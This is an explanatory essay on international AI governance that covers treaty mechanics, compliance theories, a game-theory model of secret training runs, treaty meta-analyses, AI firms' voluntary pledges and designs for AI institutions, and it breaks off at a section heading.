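# What an international AI governance mechanism needs beyond agreed rules: organisations, enforcement and social conditions

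## What an international mechanism is made of

International AI governance is the effort by states, companies and other organisations to agree how people may build and use AI across borders, and to carry out those agreements. Most of the work so far has gone into reaching agreement. Since 2019 the OECD (a grouping of mostly rich democracies), UNESCO, the G7 and several AI summits have issued principles and pledges. The texts overlap heavily, with calls for AI to be safe, transparent and under human control.

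No worldwide body can enter an AI developer's data centre, demand its records or fine it for breaking a pledge. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI that gives advice and a Global Dialogue that hosts discussion. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The closest equivalent to a worldwide enforcer is a regional body, the European Commission, which can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It has these powers because the EU's 27 member states had already allowed EU institutions to make and apply law on their territory, which few other governments have been willing to do on any subject.

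American and Chinese writers describe the gap in similar terms. Shortly before the UN dialogue opened in Geneva, Katy Knight, who heads a US foundation concerned with technology and society, argued in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that AI governance has enough consensus but too little infrastructure. She proposed judging the meeting by the working arrangements that outlasted it, and gave little weight to the final declaration. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, wrote that governance succeeds when countries build institutions able to implement what they declare. Both are opinion pieces, and both writers have something to promote. Knight wants more philanthropic money for such institutions, and Xiao, an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was commending a Chinese government conference. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai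 object more specifically that the OECD, UNESCO and G7 principles differ in how countries are supposed to carry them out, and that no enforceable framework connects them.

### The four components

An international mechanism consists of agreed rules and three things that put them into effect: an organisation, the ability to enforce the rules, and a social and cultural environment in which people will act on them.

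An example shows what each part contributes. Suppose a group of states agree that every developer must report a very large training run before starting it. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and its size is the amount of computing power (compute) it uses, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, which President Biden chose in a 2023 order for reports to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

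The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Does a run count if the developer pauses it halfway and resumes under another name? What if two companies each train half of the model, or a company takes an old model and trains it further? Drafters have to settle such questions in advance, and on AI they have mostly not reached that stage. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general, helped lead three day-long unofficial dialogues on military AI in 2019 and 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reports that the experts on both sides accepted that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight. The Chinese participants then suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to make the human's role clearer at each. A scale like that gives an inspector something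 to check, which "appropriate oversight" alone does not.

An organisation also has to receive the reports, keep them confidential, notice when one is missing and propose a new threshold when chips improve. This work usually falls to its permanent staff, the secretariat. States sometimes try to manage without a permanent secretariat. The G20, the forum of the largest economies, rotates its secretariat among its members. According to a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, which proposed a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance, observers credit this informality with keeping the G20 going but also blame it for the group's weakness.

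The organisation also does not have to be a single body. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicts a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further and recommends building on the scattered arrangement that already exists. A network could work well enough for the reporting duty, with national offices collecting and exchanging reports, but it makes it harder to tell who was responsible when a report goes missing.

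Enforcement capability is the legal power, information, staff and leverage that an authority needs to detect a violation and respond to it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to the rule, and enforcement means penalising the party or withdrawing benefits when it is not. An authority needs engineers to tell whether a busy data centre has been training a new model or answering customers' questions, and it needs something to withhold, such as money, chips or access to a market, if it is to do more than protest. For AI, the most serious shortage may be of information. Knight writes that governments and funders place large bets using information from the companies they are trying to govern.

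The social and cultural environment covers whether the people who must act on a rule think it legitimate, trust the other parties, and have professional habits that support it. For example, it matters whether an engineer will treat a late report as a serious lapse, and whether an official will pass on bad news about the country's most admired company. In his half of the joint essay with Fu, Allen observed that Washington and Beijing had no sustained official dialogue on AI and national security, and he cautioned that the understandings reached in the unofficial talks belonged to the experts and not necessarily to their governments. This component is the hardest to specify. Because almost any failure can be blamed on "culture", it is a useful explanation only where someone can point to evidence of distrust, perceived unfairness or a missing professional routine.

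Official proposals often cover only some of the components. In a 2026 appeal for action on AI, Xi Jinping called for a consensus-based global framework and for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The appeal is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Xi's list covers rules and much of detection, but it doesn't specify who would run the monitoring or whether countries could see each other's findings.

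A separate text from Fudan University divides governance capacity differently, into technical capability, institutional capability and credibility. It omits rules because it focuses on who holds capacity and how widely that capacity is spread. Anyone designing a mechanism also needs to consider rules, because even a well-equipped inspectorate can fail to enforce a badly drafted duty.

### Krasner's definition of a regime

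Scholars of international relations have long called much of this a regime. In 1982 the American political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in an area of international affairs. The reporting example contains all four. Principles, for Krasner, are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, such as the belief that very large runs can produce dangerous abilities. Norms are general standards of rights and obligations, such as the idea that states owe one another a warning. Rules are specific instructions, such as the 10^26 threshold. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making collective choices, such as a yearly vote on changing the threshold.

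Krasner's definition of a regime usefully covers informal understandings, because it does not require a treaty. Its emphasis on expectations also explains why an arrangement can influence behaviour without anyone policing it. Each government reports because it expects the others to. But the definition does not include a secretariat, inspectors, a budget or penalties. Krasner left these out because he was asking, in the 1982 article, whether regimes have any influence beyond the power and interests of states, and a definition that included successful enforcement would have answered that question in advance. The article does discuss custom and shared knowledge, as forces that help create regimes.

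The omission matters a good deal to anyone designing a mechanism. By Krasner's test, AI arguably already has the beginnings of a regime, since principles and norms have been converging for years, yet hardly any developer has to do anything differently as a result. A 2024 report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, comes closer to a working definition, describing global AI governance as a process in which governments, companies and others jointly formulate and implement principles, standards, laws and institutions. This adds implementation, organisations and private firms, but still leaves out consequences for a breach.

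### How a text becomes an obligation

Whether a rule is legally binding depends on what its drafters intended. A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be governed by international law, whatever they call it. A declaration, a set of principles or a code of conduct normally creates no legal duty. The verbs are a fair guide, since treaties use "shall" and non-binding texts tend to use "should". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, uses "we should" for its proposals, including a larger voice for developing countries.

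Whether international rules are legally binding does not determine how much effect they have in practice. The Basel Committee's standards on how much capital banks must hold are non-binding, but regulators across the world have written them into national law. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectorate to check compliance.

A treaty fully binds a state only when the treaty is in force and that state has ratified it. Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments then sign it. Signing usually signals an intention to join, and requires only that a state not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. By ratifying, a state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to operate, when the condition set in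 its text is met.

A treaty enters into force only after a set number of countries, or particular countries, have ratified it, and the choice of condition has large effects. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024 that needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear technology. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. If the reporting duty were in a treaty that needed only a few ratifications, the treaty could enter into force among countries that train no large models. Requiring ratification by the countries that do train them would avoid that outcome, but would let any one of them block the treaty.

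### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

Once the treaty is in force, it binds states but not the companies that train models. Implementation is the work a government does to turn its international duty into a domestic one, which takes a law, a budget, an office and paperwork. Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the rule causes.

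People use these terms loosely. The differences are easier to see in a numerical example with four invented states, one year after the reporting duty came into force.

| State | Passed a reporting law? | Runs above 10^26 | Reports filed | Reports developers would have filed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

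State A complied fully, but the treaty achieved nothing there because its developers already told their government about every run. State B has done nothing to implement the treaty, but it has broken no reporting duty because nobody on its territory can afford a run large enough to report. State C is the only state where a developer failed to report a run, but it is also where the treaty produced its only new information. Suppose that developers in state D had planned four runs above the threshold and reduced each to just below it because of the rule. The rule would have changed their behaviour, but not in the way its drafters wanted.

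Across the four states, developers reported seven of eight runs, a compliance rate of 88%. Three of those reports were made because of the treaty, all in the country with the violation. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply well with many treaties because those treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism works. Evaluators most need the figures in the last column of the table, but they can't observe them directly and have to estimate them by comparison with the years before the treaty or with similar countries outside it. Even the three additional reports only give a government information, which makes nobody safer until an official reads it and can act on it.

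### Few firms, few states and a narrow chip supply

Some features of AI make it look easier to govern than most technologies. One is that training the most capable models is so expensive that only a small number of companies or state bodies, called frontier developers, can do it. Most of them are in the United States or China. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, but the leading developers have also moved to larger runs.

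The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines sold only by ASML in the Netherlands, and on specialised memory that comes almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one. An agreement among the governments of these few places could cover nearly all frontier training, while even a treaty with 150 parties would cover very little of it without the United States and China.

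The same concentration weakens the governments that would have to act. According to the Fudan University text on capacity, states make the rules, while large technology companies hold the computing power and data and do much of the work of setting safety standards. Knight adds that the companies also hold technical talent and the means of testing models. A regulator may therefore know which five firms to watch but still depend on them to explain what it finds.

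Concentration also affects which countries feel ruled by others. Xiao reports that the UN scientific panel now describes the "AI divide" in terms of who has the capacity to shape the technology, rather than who has access to it, and lists export controls on advanced chips among the barriers that deepen it. For an American official, the chip supply chain is leverage, perhaps the best available for enforcing an AI agreement. A government subject to those controls sees the same supply chain as a tool that a rival already uses against it, and may doubt that a treaty would change who controls it.

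The compute chokepoint constrains the training of models far more than their use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone with modest equipment can copy and run the model. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold that covers five companies this year may miss a capable sixth within a few years.

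## Finding out why agreed rules are not carried out

A government that finds a treaty partner ignoring a rule has to work out why before it can choose a remedy, because a fine will not help a ministry that lacks the staff to write a required report, and clearer wording will not stop deliberate cheating. Since the early 1990s, lawyers and political scientists have argued over whether breaches are more often deliberate or the result of unclear rules and limited capacity. Scholars in the managerial school see most breaches as administrative problems that states can solve with clarification, help and time. Those in the enforcement school think that states break demanding rules when they gain from it, and that only the prospect of a penalty stops them.

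### Ambiguity, capacity and time

In *On Compliance*, the best-known managerial account, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could, because it is unclear how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find the assumption plausible because states shape treaties to suit their interests and can stay out of the ones they dislike. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it largely out of routine, because weighing the pros and cons again every time would use up scarce staff time, and an official who argues for open violation has a hard case to make.

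If most states mean to comply, most breaches need an explanation other than bad faith. Chayes and Chayes offer three, and the first is ambiguity. The 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile systems allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably within the rule. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union later built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the first radars had been a test. More detailed drafting helps only up to a point because, as in tax law, each precise definition creates new loopholes.

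Their second explanation is lack of capacity. Some governments do not have the staff, money or technical knowledge to implement a treaty at home. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to report their consumption of those chemicals every year. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully done so. A group of experts set up by the members found that most of the others were developing countries without the technical knowledge to collect the figures.

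The third is time. Industries take years to change, so many parties will be falling short if they are counted soon after signing. Drafters often allow for this by asking for little at first. The parties to the ozone agreements promised in 1985 to cooperate on research, agreed in 1987 to cut the main chemicals by 50%, and agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely.

Chayes and Chayes conclude that a regime should aim for an acceptable overall level of compliance rather than perfect compliance. The acceptable level depends on what the treaty protects. An ozone agreement can still work if some reports are late, but a limit on dangerous AI training might fail because of one secret run.

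The three explanations do not apply equally well to AI. Ambiguity is a serious problem, as the questions about paused and shared training runs showed. Lack of capacity could explain why a small government has no AI office, but it is a weak explanation for a company worth a trillion dollars. The passage of time hurts regulators as well as helping those they regulate, because a technical rule may be out of date before governments have finished putting it into law.

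Unclear wording, too little time and limited political capacity do not explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe had clear wording and gave its parties enough time, and states with more political capacity did not comply better than the rest.

### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply and that penalties are rare, but dispute the conclusion that penalties are unimportant. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts the mistakes at the next concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. The board member decides that rehearsals were a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

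States tend to choose treaties they can easily comply with. Downs and colleagues therefore consider the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Under a shallow treaty, a state gains little by cheating, so few cheat and punishment is unnecessary. Under a deep treaty, every party could gain substantially by cheating, so evidence about shallow treaties cannot show how states would behave under a deep one.

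Much of the evidence concerns what happens when rules become stricter. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, let a country accused of a breach block the ruling against it, and members used sanctions under it only once. When governments agreed much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, with time limits for disputes and rulings that take effect unless every member objects. European states similarly gave their common court more power as they integrated further. Governments probably would not have accepted such intrusive procedures if they thought them useless, though neither case proves that stronger enforcement was necessary.

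Downs and colleagues also describe a demanding treaty with weak enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and several navies exceeded the limits. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. Training officials or offering them technical help would not have prevented this. Some of the other examples are less convincing. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a 33,000-ton limit, but the United States relied on a clause allowing extra weight for protection, so the case is partly one of ambiguity. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

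Downs and colleagues' theory has more trouble explaining nuclear arms control. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40% and did not provide for penalties. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the cuts might have happened without the treaty. They may be right, but a critic could use the same argument to call almost any successful treaty shallow.

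The two schools read the ozone agreement differently. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and conclude that the treaty required little. Chayes and Chayes point to the missing reports. Both can be correct, since a country may find it easy to cut emissions but hard to produce the statistics. It is therefore safer to examine each obligation separately than to ask why the treaty as a whole succeeded or failed.

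In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs says the managerial school considers formal enforcement almost irrelevant. Chayes and Chayes are more cautious, accepting that states sometimes break rules deliberately and that some sign human rights treaties without intending to honour them. The disagreement is over how often states break rules deliberately, and whether they would do so more often as rules became more demanding. The second point matters more for AI, because the agreements under discussion, such as limits on training, would be far more demanding for the leading developers than any they have accepted so far.

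### Do treaties change their members or only select them?

A related problem arises when researchers measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. The political scientist Beth Simmons made this comparison in 2000 for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons found that countries that had accepted it imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not, and concluded that the legal promise had kept governments from imposing more.

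von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same case. A country with a strong economy and a finance ministry committed to open markets is more likely to accept Article VIII, and also less likely to restrict payments whether or not it has promised anything. Researchers can adjust for the state of the economy, because they have figures for it. They have none for the ministry's commitment. After using a statistical model intended to allow for such unobserved factors, von Stein found that the promise itself had little effect. The treaty had mostly screened its members, meaning that it had sorted the countries that were going to behave well from the rest.

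Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection was a problem but argued that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors were distributed. They also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, meaning that the countries that join may be the better-behaved ones and still behave better for having joined. This theoretical point has held up well.

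Screening is useful because governments can judge which others are likely to be reliable by their willingness to make a demanding promise. But a designer cannot expect the same results from reluctant members as from willing ones. If an AI treaty began with ten states that already supervised their developers, and all ten complied, that would be little evidence of what an eleventh would do.

### When cheating pays

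Game theory makes the enforcement argument more precise. Suppose two states have agreed not to train models above a certain size. In each round, say three months, each state either keeps the rule or breaks it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points (R, the reward for cooperation). If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets less than 1. If both break it, each gets 1 (P, the punishment payoff). The points stand for whatever the governments value, such as security or income.

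In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get a payoff of 1, though both would have preferred 3.

Repetition can make cooperation possible, because a state that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose each state complies until it discovers a breach and then never complies again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Let k be the number of rounds in which a cheating state gains before the other side responds.

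A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k rounds and then P for ever, which is worth

T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + Pδ^k/(1−δ).

Compliance is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. If the other side responds after one round, δ must be at least 0.5, which is not very demanding. If the response takes four rounds, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. Raising the temptation also raises the minimum δ, as the table shows.

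| Gain from cheating (T) | Lowest δ if punished after 1 round | Lowest δ if punished after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Doubts about whether the agreement will last also lower δ. If a government values the next quarter at 95% of this one but sees a 10% chance each quarter that the deal will collapse for unrelated reasons, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is just enough to sustain compliance when the temptation is 5 and detection takes a year, but it is too low when the temptation is 20, even if the other side responds after one quarter.

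Downs and colleagues analysed a similar game about trade, in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and δ is 0.95. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, whether or not that loss matches the harm done to the other country.

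All this assumes that a cheat who is caught goes back to the ordinary bad outcome, P, which may not hold in AI. Suppose a year of secret training produces a model that speeds up the cheat's research or gives it a military advantage. The cheat then gets a higher payoff, L, in every round after discovery, and L replaces P in the formula. If L is 2, the required δ with a one-round delay rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If L is 3, the same as the payoff from cooperating, the required δ is 1, and no government that discounts the future at all will comply. Because retaliation comes too late, a mechanism would have to prevent the breach or catch it before the model was finished. The other state can work this out too, and may break the agreement first because it fears falling behind.

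Whether an AI lead would last that long is an open empirical question. If rivals could copy the advance within a few months, L would fall back towards P and the ordinary model would apply again.

The game also leaves out much of what Chayes and Chayes care about. In it, each government is a single calculating actor, and everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Under the strategy described here, a misunderstanding would end cooperation for ever, so real agreements need a way to sort out innocent breaches before anyone retaliates.

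### What 224 studies found about treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to settle such questions with data. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. Since one study might measure child labour and another trade flows, the researchers converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty.

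Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. A few results were the opposite of what was intended; the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, that outside trade and finance, treaties with penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. One possible reason is that they partly enforce themselves, since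 a country that closes its market can expect its partners to close theirs.

This appears to support the enforcement school over the managerial school's hope that transparency would do much to secure compliance. Penalties still depend on someone discovering the breach, so this does not show that monitoring is useless. More likely, discovering a breach achieves little when no consequences follow.

The findings are tentative for several reasons. Countries choose which treaties to join, so most of the underlying studies face the same selection problem as the research on Article VIII. Governments also choose how treaties are designed, and those that agree to penalties may be the most serious about the goal and might have done better than others even without penalties. Strongly enforced treaties outside trade are rare, so the result on enforcement probably depends on a small number of agreements.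 The Z-statistic used as the common scale grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and economists have far more data on trade than anyone has on security. A result of "no significant effect" can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that researchers had too few observations to tell.

The published protocol for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already included comparisons by policy field and by enforcement mechanism, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked whichever split gave a striking answer.

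Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders reports much smaller treaty effects when researchers measured from ratification than from signature, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. A less encouraging explanation is selection, meaning that governments sign when they have already begun to change. Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects. That would suit an AI agreement among the few states that matter most, though selection could also explain this finding if the small groups consisted of like-minded countries.

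### The record of AI pledges

The main international and American pledges on advanced AI are voluntary. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen note in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that non-binding rules, such as insurance requirements and conditions for publishing research, can have non-legal enforcement. The three best-known sets of AI pledges have had little such enforcement.

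The White House obtained the first set of voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

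The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. (The paper gives the average on that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) Every company published information about its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

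A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The scores also don't show what any company would have done without the pledge.

Ambiguity explains a good part of this record. The companies had promised in general terms to advance privacy and protect children, without saying what would count. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, partly because of the wording. In July 2023 the pledge covered models more powerful than any then on the market, but by September its scope had changed to models more powerful than each company's own best. Some commitments also suited some signatories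 badly. For example, companies that mostly did not develop models had promised to guard model weights.

Lack of capacity explains much less, since Apple could afford anything on the list. But Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, so lack of time may account for some of its low score. The lack of incentive is easier to see, because companies did best where disclosure helped them sell a product, and the White House set up no system to check the rest. The scores also show signs of selection. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%, though both had had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments when it signed.

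The second set, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a US group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's undated list of what the signatories have published, in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that twelve of the twenty had published a framework and six had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung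 had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the gap may be a matter of time, since the UK government was still adding names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

A deadline and a named document made the Seoul pledge much easier to check than most of the White House ones, and an outside group could check it without anyone's permission. But publishing a framework is easier than holding back a model that a competitor might release, and companies have been careful about promising to do the latter. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This suggests a problem of incentives that clearer drafting would not remove. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each company's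 restraint depends on what it expects the others to do.

There is less evidence of how companies have carried out the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, from 2023. It lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and Wang and colleagues point out that companies did not sign up to it as they did to the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers all answer the same questions about how they apply the code, and it published the first answers that April. By September it had analysed reports from 20 organisations. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers.

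The scheme addresses one managerial complaint, because a common questionnaire makes it clearer what a company should describe. It does less about the other causes of non-compliance. A developer that ignores the code can decline to report, and one that reports can leave out its failures with little risk of being noticed. Those who respond are also likely to be the ones with something good to say. The scheme lacks a way to detect failures and a reason for companies to take part. Until it has both, a growing number of reports will mainly show that more companies are willing to fill in the form.

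### A short diagnostic procedure

The four causes need different remedies, so it helps to check them in order for a particular failure. In the earlier example, a treaty requires developers to report very large training runs, but developers in one state reported three out of four.

1. Is the rule unclear? Give the facts to two people who know the subject and ask them separately whether the developer broke the rule. Perhaps the run was really two runs, each below the threshold. If they disagree, the drafters need to settle the meaning before anyone discusses penalties.

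2. Did the party lack capacity? Find out whether the state had passed a law, named an office to receive reports and told developers how to file them, and whether the deadline left enough time. If similar states with similar budgets managed it, this explanation is weaker. Where it holds, the remedy is help or a later deadline.

3. Did the party lack an incentive? Estimate what the developer gained by staying silent, such as secrecy from competitors, and what it stood to lose. The government may have had its own reasons to look away. If silence was worth more than the likely penalty, more training for officials will not help. The parties have to raise the cost of a breach, or make reporting worth something.

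4. Would anyone have noticed? Ask how the missing run came to light and how long that took. If a journalist found it by chance a year later, there may be others, and the count of three out of four is itself unreliable. Better monitoring comes first in that case, since a penalty that arrives after several rounds of profitable cheating has to be much larger, and may be useless if the lead is permanent.

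In practice, most failures will have more than one cause, and a party that is cheating has good reason to claim that it misunderstood the rule or lacked the resources to follow it. The easiest test is to accept the excuse once, which means clarifying the rule or providing the help, setting a new deadline, and seeing whether the party submits its report.

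## Designing the organisation

A government that breaks a rule because it misread the text needs clarification, one that lacks staff needs help, and one that expects to get away with it needs to face a penalty. An organisation that is good at providing one of these may be bad at providing another, so designers should decide what the organisation is for before they negotiate its voting rules and budget.

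### Seven possible functions

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) gather 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sort them into seven models by function. They mostly describe the proposals and collect the main objections, leaving later research to judge how well each model works.

A body for scientific consensus gives governments a shared account of the facts. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and avoids prescribing policy. An AI version could keep a database of incidents, register the most important systems and report on how fast capabilities are changing. It could not make anyone act on its findings. It would also start from a weaker position than the IPCC, which built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments. Researchers studying AI often need data that companies keep private, whereas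 climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

Forums for political consensus, such as the G7 or the annual conference of a treaty's members, help governments agree on a response and can set informal standards while a treaty is stalled. A large forum tends to settle for whatever its least willing member will accept, while a small one may leave out countries whose cooperation it needs. For AI, disagreement over whom to invite is usually about China.

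Bodies that coordinate policy and regulation turn a broad agreement into matching national rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. For AI, Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify national regulators and leave them to inspect companies, so that a company would have to show its secrets only to its own government. Members would put up trade barriers against countries whose regulators were not certified, and against any country that used AI from those countries in its supply chains. The scheme depends on whether members are willing to give up trade and whether the organisation can update its standards fast enough to keep up with AI.

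An enforcement body can license an activity, track the materials it needs and send inspectors. This is what most people mean by an "IAEA for AI", and it is the best suited of the seven models to finding a party that is hiding something. It needs a treaty that gives its inspectors the right to enter sites, and members that have a reason to accept inspections.

Emergency bodies warn their members of danger and coordinate the response. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed to notify each other early of nuclear accidents. One AI proposal would adapt Interpol's "red notices" to alert governments to a particular system. A warning may come too late to do much good, since nobody can recall model weights that people have already copied.

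Joint research bodies pool money and talent, as the physics laboratory CERN does. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, has called for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggest a joint project on safety alone. They warn that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, and that giving it access to those models could lead to leaks. A joint project also does not stop others from building the same thing, so some proposals would give it a monopoly on advanced AI, which would require an enforcement body as well.

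Bodies that distribute benefits, as Gavi does with vaccines, give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader and a laggard can both gain if the laggard stops racing in return for access to the technology. This bargain is most attractive to a country with little hope of catching up, so it would suit most governments better than it would suit China's. More capable technology may also be more dangerous to share.

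To apply the duty to report very large training runs, an organisation would need at least to coordinate members, so that every country counts operations in the same way, and to enforce the duty by looking for unreported runs. Sharing benefits might attract more members. The IAEA does all three for nuclear energy, which it both promotes and inspects. Combining promotion with inspection gives poorer members a stake in the organisation, but it also gives staff a reason to present the technology favourably.

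### One body, several bodies or a network

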